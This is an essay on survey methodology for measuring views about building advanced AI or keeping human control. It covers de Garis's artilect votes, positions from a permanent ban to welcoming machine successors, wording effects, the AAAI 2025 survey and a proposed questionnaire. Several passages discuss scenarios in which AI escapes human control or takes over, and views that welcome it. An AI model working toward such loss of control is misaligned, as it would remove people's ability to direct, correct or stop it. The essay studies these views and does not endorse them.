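# Surveying experts on whether to develop advanced AI or keep human control

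## The question and an early vote on it

Surveys about advanced AI ask people whether humanity should build machines that match or exceed human beings at most intellectual work, or hold back to keep control. Advanced AI includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine about as capable as a person across most tasks, and superintelligence, which usually means a machine well beyond any person. Human control means people's ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems and to keep the final say over humanity's future. Academics, campaigners and polling firms have put versions of the question to AI scientists and the general public, and some lecturers have put it to their audiences.

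Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who in 2008 directed a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, was one of those lecturers. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008), his paper for the first conference on AGI, describes a vote he usually held at the end of his talks. He called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expected their mental capacities to reach trillions of trillions of times the human level. He began his question, "Do you feel personally that humanity should build artilects, these godlike massively intelligent machines", and then named the risk that the machines, once highly advanced, might decide to wipe out humanity. The audience could answer yes or no.

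De Garis called those in favour Cosmists, after the cosmos, and those against Terrans, after the earth. He wrote that the result was usually around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60, but did not say how many talks or voters there were, or which audiences leaned which way. In a popular article on the same theme, *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), he wrote that his audiences always split about evenly, and he described the vote as a choice of which view people sympathised with more. People can sympathise with a view without wanting humanity to act on it, so the two accounts leave some doubt about what exactly people voted on. They also leave some doubt about how close the votes were, since 60/40 is not an even split.

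De Garis added that most people, including himself, were highly ambivalent, both awed by what artilects could become and horrified at the prospect of a war over them. His own views show how much a yes-or-no answer can leave out. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) said he was both a Cosmist and a Terran. He considered never creating artilects a worse tragedy than human extinction, but he also wanted to raise the alarm early enough for humanity to stop the machines if it chose to. He opposed stopping the work at that time because he thought brain-like computers would be too useful for the next 30 years or so, and he considered the rise of the artilect probably inevitable anyway. In the popular article, he called himself a Cosmist in private and a man of mixed feelings in public.

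De Garis inferred from the even split that the coming conflict would be all the more divisive and bitter. He expected household robots to become smarter every year, the gap to human intelligence to narrow, and political parties to form around the question of whether to continue making machines smarter. The Terrans would realise that they must strike while they could still win, the Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves, and the two sides would fight with late 21st-century weapons, killing billions.

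That argument depends very little on the vote. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (De Garis, 1990), written in 1989, already forecasts a bitter ideological conflict on a planetary and military scale, and it mentions no vote. In *Hugo de Garis*, an interview by Nason (2007), de Garis found it "even gloomier" that most individuals were themselves torn about evenly between the two sides. This seems a strange reason to expect a war. A vote may split 50/50 because everyone in the hall feels both pulls (ambivalence) or because the hall contains two camps with firm and opposite views (polarisation). Only polarisation looks like two armies, and a yes-or-no count does not distinguish it from ambivalence.

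### The positions a poll has to record

De Garis's own writings contain positions and doubts that his yes-or-no ballot left out. In the 1990 article he imagined a ban, "or at least a moratorium", and then asked whether it should stay in force forever. In the 2001 manuscript of his book, also called *The Artilect War*, he wrote that robot owners might one day ask whether humanity should cap machine intelligence at a level that is useful without being threatening, and whether anyone could stop its rise politically, militarily or economically. The 2008 paper describes a third camp, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

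By the autumn of 2026, most positions in the range had public defenders. *Build as fast as possible* is the hardest to attribute to a named person. The nearest case is President Trump. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), he told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. This is a loose fit, because a person can refuse international rules without wanting maximum speed.

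Supporters of *build with safeguards* are easier to identify. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is one of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names him among the technology leaders at odds with Trump over calls for more government oversight. This position is not sharply separated from the next one, since Scripps News also reported that the heads of two leading AI companies had told the UN Security Council they were willing to slow down.

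Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher, holds the position *wait until control is shown*. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and control, and strong public support.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar hold that humanity should *never build* superintelligence, and their bill of September 2026 would ban it permanently. For other advanced AI, their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes only a pause until a new federal agency has set rules and a review process. They would leave tools like ChatGPT alone. Casar told reporters that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future",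 which is a weaker position than supporting a permanent ban.

The last position is to *accept or welcome machine successors*. A survey should offer accepting and welcoming as separate answers, because a combined answer would group people who want machine successors with people who are only resigned to them. De Garis's ranking of artilects above human survival is a first-hand case of welcoming. Dan Faggella is a more recent case. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises him as thinking that humanity has a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed AI developer at one of the big laboratories who accepts machine rule but does not want it. He expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, but he saw no way to stop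 superintelligence and feared human extinction more.

Others hold views close to this position but not quite the same. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, an interview in Japanese, that people should raise AI as they raise children, who eventually become independent. He rejects control, but he expects humans and machines to live side by side. Journalists have begun to use "AI successionists" for people who would hand the world to AI even if humanity goes extinct. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group, roughly the Cyborgs de Garis described eighteen years earlier. They also want something posthuman to replace the biological species, but insist that it be a transformed version of human beings.

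The first four positions concern whether and when to build. The fifth concerns who should be in charge afterwards and is compatible with almost any speed, so the five do not form a single scale from fast to never. A third matter, which de Garis also raised, is whether anyone could enforce a halt. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes a majority in the AI research community that either does not support halting AGI research or believes a halt would be unenforceable. These two reasons are quite different, since someone who believes a halt would be unenforceable might well support one that worked.

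People's positions also depend on what kind of AI they have in mind, and the terms are used inconsistently. The bill's sponsors define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Press reports in the Los Angeles Times and Scripps News say "exceeds", which would exclude AI that only matches human performance. The October 2025 statement refers to superintelligence, but SiliconANGLE reported it as a call to suspend AGI. Trump suggested at the UN that people rename AI "super intelligence". A respondent who has followed the news could reasonably take the word to mean any of these things.

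In one of de Garis's audiences, Sanders and Hinton would presumably both vote no, although Sanders wants a permanent ban and Hinton has signed a call for a conditional one. Faggella would vote yes. An engineer who trusted the safeguards might also vote yes, but Faggella would consider that reason irrelevant.

### Four instruments

Four kinds of count claim to measure these views, and news reports often treat them as interchangeable.

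A *survey of researchers* is meant to describe a profession. AAAI (2025), the main American learned society for AI, surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, while 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. If both percentages count the same respondents, at least 52% gave both answers (70 plus 82, less 100). Many of those who opposed a pause therefore look more like supporters of building with safeguards than of building fast, though the 70% figure alone might suggest the latter.

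A *poll of the public* tries to describe the views of a country's adults, most of whom have no professional knowledge of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, polled 2,000 US adults in 2025. SiliconANGLE reports that 64% believed efforts to develop superhuman AI should either stop until the technology is proven safe or be banned outright. That figure combines two different positions. It also cannot be compared directly with AAAI's 70%, because the researchers judged a pause in research while the public judged the development of superhuman AI, under different conditions. The gap between the figures therefore reflects differences in the questions as well as in the people who answered them.

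A *vote in a room*, such as de Garis's, records the views of the people who came that day and chose to vote, just after they had heard a talk on the subject. It is cheap and quick, and it can start a good discussion. But the audience was not selected to represent any larger group, so there is no obvious way to generalize from the percentage.

A *signed statement* records only agreement. When Sanders and Casar presented their bill, several current employees of AI companies supported it, including Scholz and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Their signatures show that some people inside the companies hold this view and will say so under their own names. The percentage who agree can't be calculated from the signatures, because a list of signers doesn't record how many colleagues saw the text and declined to sign.

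### Some basic ideas of survey research

The *population* is the group that a result is supposed to describe. "AI experts" is too vague to be one, but "everyone who published a paper at a major machine-learning conference last year" is specific enough, because one can tell whether any given person belongs.

To reach a population, researchers need a *sampling frame*, the list from which they choose whom to invite. For conference authors, it might be the e-mail addresses printed on their papers. The frame rarely matches the population. An author whose address has expired belongs to the population but won't get the invitation. If the researchers wanted to describe everyone who builds advanced AI, the list would also miss company engineers who never publish.

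The *response rate* is the share of eligible invited people who answer. If researchers invite 1,000 authors and 200 complete the survey, the rate is 20%.

*Sampling error* is the chance variation that comes from asking a random sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample from a large population, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who responded. For 64% of 2,000 people this comes to about 2 percentage points either way. With 100 people it would be about 9. Because n stands under a square root, pollsters have to quadruple the sample to halve the margin. The formula covers luck in the draw and nothing else. It assumes that chance decided who was asked and that everyone asked replied.

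Experts invited to take a survey usually don't all reply, which can cause *nonresponse bias*, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from people who do not. Suppose that 1,000 researchers are evenly split over a pause. Of the 500 supporters, 30% answer the survey because the subject worries them. Of the 500 opponents, only 10% answer. The result is 150 answers for a pause and 50 against, or 75% support in a group that is evenly split. The size of the error is the share who did not answer multiplied by the difference in opinion between those who answered and those who did not. In this example, 80% did not answer, and support is 75% among respondents and about 44% among the rest. The gap is about 31 points, and 80% of that gives an error of 25 points. Inviting 10,000 researchers instead would reduce the sampling error but not the 25-point error from nonresponse.

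So a low response rate does not prove bias. If supporters and opponents had both answered at 20%, the result would have been an even split, give or take sampling error. But researchers seldom know the opinions of people who did not reply, so they have to look for indirect signs of bias, such as different response rates among senior and junior authors.

A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers caused by the wording of a question when its substance stays the same. For example, researchers could describe a project to build superintelligence as having a 90% chance of leaving humanity alive or a 10% chance of killing everyone. The odds are the same, so if more people support the project after reading the first description, the wording caused the difference.

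To find out whether it has, researchers use a *split ballot*, a survey experiment in which random groups of respondents get different wordings of the same question. Say 500 people chosen at random read the "90% alive" version and 58% of them support the project, while another 500 read the "10% dead" version and 49% support it. Because the groups were assigned at random, their underlying opinions should differ only by luck. The observed difference is 9 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. The researchers can then estimate the effect of the wording, but they still can't tell which percentage is the public's real opinion.

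## Writing the question

To answer "Should we build it?", a respondent has to make four judgements at once. They have to forecast how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI and make a value judgement about whether it would be bad if machines succeeded us. They also have to choose a policy (allow the work, pause it, ban it or attach conditions) and judge whether anyone could enforce a halt. The question therefore has the same fault as what survey researchers call a double-barrelled question, which covers two things but allows only one answer.

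### Why the parts need separate answers

A little arithmetic shows how much a single yes or no can hide. Suppose a voter expects a gain G if advanced AI turns out well and a loss L if it destroys humanity, and puts the probability of destruction at p. She should favour building if

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G/(G + L)

An expert who thinks extinction would be 99 times as bad as success would be good will accept a risk of up to 1%. If every expert would accept up to 1%, but half put the risk at 0.1% and half put it at 5%, the vote would split evenly. It would also split evenly if everyone put the risk at 5%, but half would accept no more than 1% and the other half would accept up to 10%.

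An organiser who sees only the 50/50 result can't tell these situations apart. If people share a threshold but disagree about the risk, better evidence could bring them together. If they agree about the risk but differ in what they will accept, more research on the risk may not change anyone's vote. Few people calculate like this, and some refuse to weigh extinction against any gain, but they still combine a belief about the risk with a view of what matters.

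Votes also depend on what people think is feasible. A voter may put the risk at 5%, find it unacceptable and still vote to build, because she expects a less careful country to go ahead if hers does not. Her vote looks the same as one cast out of enthusiasm. Someone else may think loss of control very unlikely and still want a halt because he worries about unemployment or criminal use of the technology.

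Surveys that separate these matters can show how they are connected. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which AI researchers who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. Their belief is partly a judgement that nobody can stop the work, while fast development is a policy. They may see no point in resisting what will happen anyway, or enthusiasts may readily believe that what they want is coming. The survey does not show which explanation is right, but a single yes-or-no question would have hidden the connection.

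Forecasts about control also need care because "losing control" can refer to several events. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, discussing a survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, said respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. She also gave their views on a narrower event, in which people lose control and a catastrophe may follow. These are different forecasts, since an AI system could operate outside human control for years without causing a catastrophe. Neither forecast shows what the respondent wants governments to do.

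### De Garis's question taken apart

The questions that de Garis expected robot owners to ask would have made a decent first draft of a questionnaire. They covered policy (whether to cap machine intelligence) and feasibility (whether anyone could stop its rise). The 2008 paper adds forecasts, such as what happens to human survival if we become "the Number 2 species". For the vote, de Garis asked a single question instead of these.

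The main clause of that question, whether "humanity should build artilects", is about policy. The phrase "despite the risk" adds a forecast. De Garis gave no probability, so each voter had to estimate the risk. The word "despite" also requires a value judgement about whether artilects are worth the danger.

He left out feasibility, but the wording assumes that humanity can choose as one body. De Garis himself gave three reasons to doubt this. He argued that curiosity and striving are built into our genes, so people will choose to build artilects; that the robot and artificial-brain industries will become the world's largest and very hard to stop; and that the Chinese and American defence ministries cannot risk letting each other get ahead. He listed all three among the Cosmists' arguments, but they are not really reasons to want artilects. A voter who finds them convincing and dreads the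 result has no good answer, because de Garis counts her as a Cosmist if she votes yes, and voting no means recommending something she believes impossible.

The word "godlike" sets the machines' capability extremely high, so someone who would welcome machines slightly more capable than people might vote no. It also stirs feelings that have little to do with safety. Some listeners may feel awe and others may think of idolatry, so it's hard to say which side the word helps. In *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, Wood took a plainer approach in his survey. His minimal definition of AGI does not assume that the machine is conscious or chooses its own goals, and he asked respondents whether they found it a useful starting point or would prefer a different one.

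De Garis's artilects, by contrast, "might decide" to destroy us. That phrase assumes that they form goals of their own, and experts disagree on that point. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they broadly divide into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. A voter who sees AI as a tool may say yes because she rejects the premise, but her vote would count as willingness to risk extinction.

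The phrase "wipe out humanity" names only the worst outcome. The question omits a milder possibility that de Garis describes elsewhere in the paper, in which the artilects leave the planet for bigger things and ignore "puny humans". It also doesn't mention any specific benefit. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, has raised a similar objection to a recent survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking for the probability of human extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

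The objection is reasonable, but researchers cannot find out what people think about extinction without mentioning it. A supporter of de Garis's wording could add that extinction is what the two sides disagree about, and that a question that omits it would mislead the audience. A practical compromise is to ask a neutral question about policy first and mention extinction only later, so that it can't influence the policy answer.

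Finally, a yes-or-no ballot cannot record many of the positions described in the previous section. Someone who wanted only to cap machine intelligence would probably vote no, alongside supporters of a permanent ban. The Cyborgs are harder to classify. De Garis expected Terrans to lump them with the Cosmists, but he noted that some Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict, because everyone could become an artilect. The ambivalent majority he described had to pick a side or abstain.

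### What a policy question has to fix

People need to know what a halt involves before they can usefully support or oppose it. The October 2025 statement that Hinton signed is a good test case because it is much more specific than de Garis's question. The text quoted by SiliconANGLE gives both conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus and public support, but leaves several questions open.

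It is better to describe what the system can do, in everyday words, than to use a label such as "AGI", which people understand differently. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* notes that there is no universally accepted test for AGI, which makes claims about it hard to verify. Two respondents could therefore disagree about whether a halt on AGI would affect a product they already use. It is also better to add that the rule would not affect less capable tools.

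A question about a halt should specify who would stop and what they would stop doing. A halt could apply to the largest companies, to every company, or to universities and armies as well. It could cover research, the training of new systems or only their sale. Examples make the scope clearer. GovAI's *New Survey* describes a survey on good practice in AI development in which researchers told participants that "AGI labs" meant mainly organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The researchers also included Microsoft and Meta because of their similar research. Participants could disagree with that classification, but they knew which organisations they were judging.

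A six-month halt, a ten-year halt and a permanent halt are different policies, and many people would support one of them and oppose another.

The halt could end on a set date, after a technical result or by a political decision. The October statement would keep the prohibition until both scientists and the public were satisfied. A respondent who wants scientists alone to decide should therefore oppose the statement as written, even though she agrees with one of its conditions.

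*Who judges that people have achieved control.* The statement requires a consensus but does not specify whose. It could be a consensus of company engineers, academic researchers, a national regulator or an international panel. The choice may matter more to respondents than the technical condition, since a person who distrusts the companies is unlikely to support a pause that the companies can end by declaring their own systems safe.

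De Garis's argument about defence ministries applies to almost any national ban. Unless the question specifies whether rival countries would stop too, some respondents will imagine a worldwide agreement and others will imagine their own country stopping alone. They will then give opposite answers even though they agree about everything else.

A question that spelled out all six points would run to a page, and respondents would lose track of what was being asked. Pollsters can put the definitions on a separate screen, keep some points the same for everyone, and vary only the one or two they most want to study.

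### How wording and format move the answers

Even when a question's content is clear, its wording and format affect the answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review that Kalton and Schuman read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1981, covers the treatment of "don't knows", balanced questions, acquiescence, middle options and question order, among other topics. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many split-ballot experiments on these points in the 1970s and collected them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981).

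The best known wording effect comes from a 1940 experiment, which Donald Rugg published in 1941. Interviewers asked one sample of Americans whether the United States should *allow* public speeches against democracy, and a comparable sample whether it should *forbid* them. Not allowing a speech is logically the same as forbidding it, but 62% of the first group answered no and only 46% of the second answered yes. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1974, Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches, but the gap remained, with about 44% who would not allow them and 28% who would forbid them.

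Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed as a further explanation in 1986 that people with weak opinions dislike both allowing and forbidding things, so they answer no to either question. If that is right, the effect should be largest on subjects people have thought little about, which for most of the public probably include advanced AI. A pollster who asks whether the government should *ban* superintelligence may therefore find less support for a ban than one who asks whether the government should *allow* superintelligence and counts the no answers.

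*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser asked people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. They gave another random group the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. Since the groups were comparable and the figures add up to 117%, it seems that at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. When a third group had to choose between the two causes, about 46% chose individuals, compared with the 60% who blamed individuals in the agree/disagree version.

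Surveys on AI often use this format. Participants in the GovAI survey rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, and on average they agreed with every one. Much of this is probably real consensus, since acquiescence alone could hardly produce the 98% agreement that some statements received. But every statement recommended that labs do something, so participants who tend to agree with whatever they are shown would have added to the apparent consensus on all of them. The researchers could have measured this effect by reversing some statements for half of the participants, for example by stating that labs may release a system without an outside evaluation.

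Disagreement can be just as hard to interpret. In the survey that Tech Brew covered, four in ten respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead. The first group may want a ban, a pause or a pace just short of the maximum.

Offering *"don't know"* matters because people readily give opinions on things they have never heard of. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. In Schuman and Presser's experiments with real issues, explicitly inviting people to say they had no opinion typically moved about a fifth of respondents into the "don't know" group. A public poll on superintelligence that doesn't offer this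 choice will count many guesses as opinions. But if "don't know" is too easy to choose, people who hold a view but feel unsure of it may choose it to save effort.

A *middle option* has a similar effect. Schuman and Presser found that explicitly offering one usually raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 points, compared with leaving respondents to volunteer it. The balance between the remaining sides generally changed little. Whether to offer a middle option therefore matters most to anyone who wants to claim a majority. Suppose 55% favour a pause and 45% oppose it when there is no middle option. If offering one draws away 20% of each side, support falls to 44% and opposition to 36%, so support loses its majority but leads by the same ratio.

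Middle answers to questions about advanced AI are also hard to interpret. Someone who chooses "Neither agree nor disagree" may be indifferent, torn, or willing to support a halt on conditions that the question left out. The GovAI survey offered both a middle option and "I don't know", which at least separates people who don't know from the rest. A policy question works better if it lists the intermediate positions as answers, so that people can choose safeguards or a conditional halt.

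*Question order* can greatly change people's answers. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 37% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether Russia should let American reporters do the same. People who had just claimed a right for their own side apparently felt obliged to grant it to the other. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got about 55% and 75%. The gap narrowed because many more people said yes when the question came first.

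In a survey on AI, questions about rival countries could influence the answers to later questions. A respondent who has just said that China should stop building superintelligence may find it awkward to say that her own country should continue. A forecast of extinction placed just before a question about a pause could also increase support for the pause. Researchers can measure both effects by reversing the order for a random half of the sample.

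*One-sided preambles* give respondents a reason to favour only one answer. Schuman and Presser asked whether the United States should send troops if a situation like Vietnam developed elsewhere, and about 18% said yes. When they added the words "to stop a communist takeover", support rose to about 33%. The added words give the troops a purpose, so the two groups were judging slightly different policies, and the difference in support isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. De Garis's "despite the risk" is also a relevant consideration, but he offered it on one side only. A fair preamble gives one argument from each side, at similar length and in similar language, or gives none.

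The size of these effects in one country does not reliably predict their size in another. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) examined a wording effect that Schuman and Presser had found in the United States: mentioning freedom increased approval of allowing a speech against religion. The effect appeared in some countries but not others, which they explained by cultural values. Words like "control", "humanity" and "godlike" may well affect answers differently in different languages too, so an international survey on AI should test its wording separately in each country.

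### The AAAI survey of 2025

The AAAI survey of early 2025 shows how these problems affect a serious survey of professionals. AAAI launched it to add the views of the wider AI community to a report by 24 experienced researchers. About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. Most respondents (67%) were affiliated mainly with academia, and 19% with a corporate research environment. About half (53%) were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe.

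One item on AGI made respondents choose between two priorities. According to a forum post by van der Weij, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile, and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI. The word "acceptable" favored the first option, since hardly anyone wants a system whose risks are unacceptable. The options also don't exclude each other, because a researcher can pursue AGI and insist that its benefits justify its risks.

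The 77% may therefore include people who fear AGI, people who want it built carefully, and people who think the concept is too vague to be worth pursuing. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, has doubts about the concept herself. "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI," she told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, adding that if AGI implies replacing human intelligence, AI should augment it instead. Someone who shares her view could choose the risk-benefit option because of what AGI means to them, regardless of how dangerous they think it is. RTInsights described those who chose it as advocating a more cautious approach, but their answers alone don't establish that.

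Another item proposed halting AGI research until there is a way to fully control the systems. The 70% who opposed a pause were responding to this item. Its condition is stricter than some press coverage suggests. The Decoder described a pause "until safety mechanisms are in place", while RTInsights referred to methods for "fully controlling these systems". A researcher who thinks nobody will ever fully control a complex machine might gladly wait for safety mechanisms but reject the proposed halt, because she would see it as a permanent ban.

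What the halt covers also matters. People who work on controlling AGI may consider their work AGI research, and they could oppose a halt on AGI research because it would stop the work needed to lift the halt. Asking about a halt on training or selling AGI systems would avoid that problem.

Respondents' forecasts probably influenced their answers too. The Decoder reported that 76% of respondents in the same survey thought scaling up existing AI systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who expects AGI to be decades away has little reason to stop work on it now, but might support a halt if she thought it was close. AI has advanced a good deal since early 2025, so the same people might answer differently today even if their values haven't changed.

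Each percentage is also based on fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. Only 31%, or about 147 people, answered those on AI in physical bodies, and AAAI warned readers of that chapter to keep the self-selection in mind. About 160 people seem to have answered the questions on ethics and safety, because most of the percentages in that chapter, such as 58.75% and 71.88%, are multiples of 1/160 to within rounding. If between 147 and 260 people answered the questions on AGI, the 70% who opposed a halt were between 103 and 182 researchers.

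Seventy per cent is a clear majority against the proposal that AAAI put to respondents, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers oppose pausing in general. A few extra answer options would have shown how many of the 70% would accept a weaker condition.

### A better set of questions

The six questions below cover what de Garis asked, with each part separated. They are written for the general public, but researchers could answer them too. A short definition should come first, on a screen of its own:

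> In these questions, "advanced AI" means computer systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the people who do it for a living. The questions are not about less capable AI tools.

The definition doesn't describe the systems as godlike or assume that they are conscious or have goals. It also excludes tools that respondents may use and like, so respondents can support a halt without giving up those tools.

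> 1. Suppose that every country with a major AI industry adopted the same rule on advanced AI, and that inspectors could enforce it. Which rule would you prefer?
>    - Developers may build advanced AI without special restrictions.
>    - Developers may build it if they meet safety requirements in law.
>    - Nobody may build it until an independent international panel of scientists finds that people can reliably direct, correct and stop it.
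>    - Nobody may ever build it.
>    - Another rule (please describe it).
>    - I have no opinion.

This policy question includes assumptions about feasibility and how rivals will behave, so respondents can concentrate on what they want. The conditional halt specifies a condition and who decides whether it has been met. It requires "reliable" control because "full" control may be impossible. With the last two options, people don't have to pick a rule they don't support. "Nobody may" is closer to "not allow" than to "forbid", so it probably attracts somewhat more support for the last two rules than "ban" would. No wording is neutral, but a split ballot with "ban" would measure the difference. Half of the respondents should see the four rules in reverse order.

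> 2. Now suppose that other countries would not follow, and that the rule would apply only in your own country. Which rule would you prefer? (Same answers, with "in this country" added.)

The difference between the answers to questions 1 and 2 shows how much support for a halt depends on what other countries do. If 60% choose one of the two halts in question 1 and 35% do so in question 2, at least 25% of respondents want a halt only if other countries join, and some of them would have voted yes in de Garis's hall.

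> 3. If all the countries with major AI industries agreed to stop building advanced AI, how likely is it that the agreement would prevent anyone from building it for ten years? (0 to 100%, or "I have no opinion".)

Feasibility is a separate question, so a respondent can support a halt in question 1 and say in question 3 that it would probably fail. De Garis's ballot did not allow that combination. The ten-year period makes the forecast specific enough for two people to disagree about the same thing.

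> 4. If someone does build advanced AI, how likely is it that within 20 years people will permanently lose the ability to direct, correct or stop it? (0 to 100%, or "I have no opinion".)

This forecast question asks respondents to assume that advanced AI exists. Otherwise, a respondent who thought the technology was centuries away would give a low probability even if they believed people couldn't control it. The question covers loss of control but not extinction, which many people would consider less likely. Researchers who also want an estimate for extinction should ask for it in a separate question after this one.

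> 5. How would you feel about each of these futures? (I would welcome it / I would not welcome it but could accept it / I could not accept it / I have no opinion.)
>    - Machines have the final say over humanity's future, and people live comfortably.
>    - People gradually turn themselves into machines by adding components to their brains.
>    - Human beings have died out peacefully, and machines carry on civilisation.

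These are the value judgements. Nobody kills anyone in the three futures, because otherwise an objection to killing could be mistaken for an objection to machine successors. Each future has its own item, so Cyborgs can choose the one they want without endorsing the others. Separate items also distinguish people who mind losing the final say from people who mind only the end of the species. The answer options separate welcoming a future from accepting it, for the reason given in the previous section.

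> 6. How strong do you find the reasons for building advanced AI? How strong do you find the reasons against building it? (For each: very strong, fairly strong, not very strong, not at all strong, or "I have no opinion".)

Two ratings are necessary because a single scale from "for" to "against" would put torn and indifferent people together in the middle. With two ratings, someone who is torn can answer "very strong" to both.

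The policy questions come first so that thoughts about lost control and human extinction don't influence the answers. But respondents may then adjust their forecasts to justify the rule they have chosen, so a random half of the sample should answer questions 3 to 5 before questions 1 and 2. If the policy answers differ between the halves, the researchers should report both results. A lecturer with time for only one show of hands could use question 1 alone, with its answer options on a slide, which would take little longer than a yes-or-no vote.

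## How wording changes AI researchers' answers

Schuman and Presser ran their experiments on the general public. AI researchers know far more about AI than most people know about crime or foreign reporters, so wording might affect researchers' answers about AI less. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has tested this with split ballots in the surveys of AI researchers it has run since 2016.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is the best documented. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered it that October. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace replies to common criticisms of the method, the team first had test respondents think aloud as they worked through the questions, to learn how they understood them. The choice of question still changed the answers a great deal,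 in one case shifting the forecast by 69 years.

### All tasks or all jobs

The survey asked one random group when machines would be able to do every task and another when they would be able to do every job. The first milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), is the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told both groups to ignore cases in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

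Respondents gave three pairs of numbers, each consisting of a year and the probability that machines would reach the milestone by then. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. They reported the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI (1,714 respondents) and 2116 for FAOL (774 respondents).

These dates are in the wrong order. If a job is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. AI Impacts has found the same reversal in every survey:

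| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the two dates and adds that the researchers still found the size of the gap unclear. Measured in years, the gap has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer. Respondents placed FAOL 3.7 times as far in the future as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

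Framing may not explain the whole gap, because the two questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". A researcher who expects a war or a long ban on AI research could therefore give an early date for HLMI and a late one for FAOL without contradicting herself.

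The FAOL group also answered other questions first. They estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about which jobs are hardest to automate may well give a later date for all jobs than someone who hasn't.

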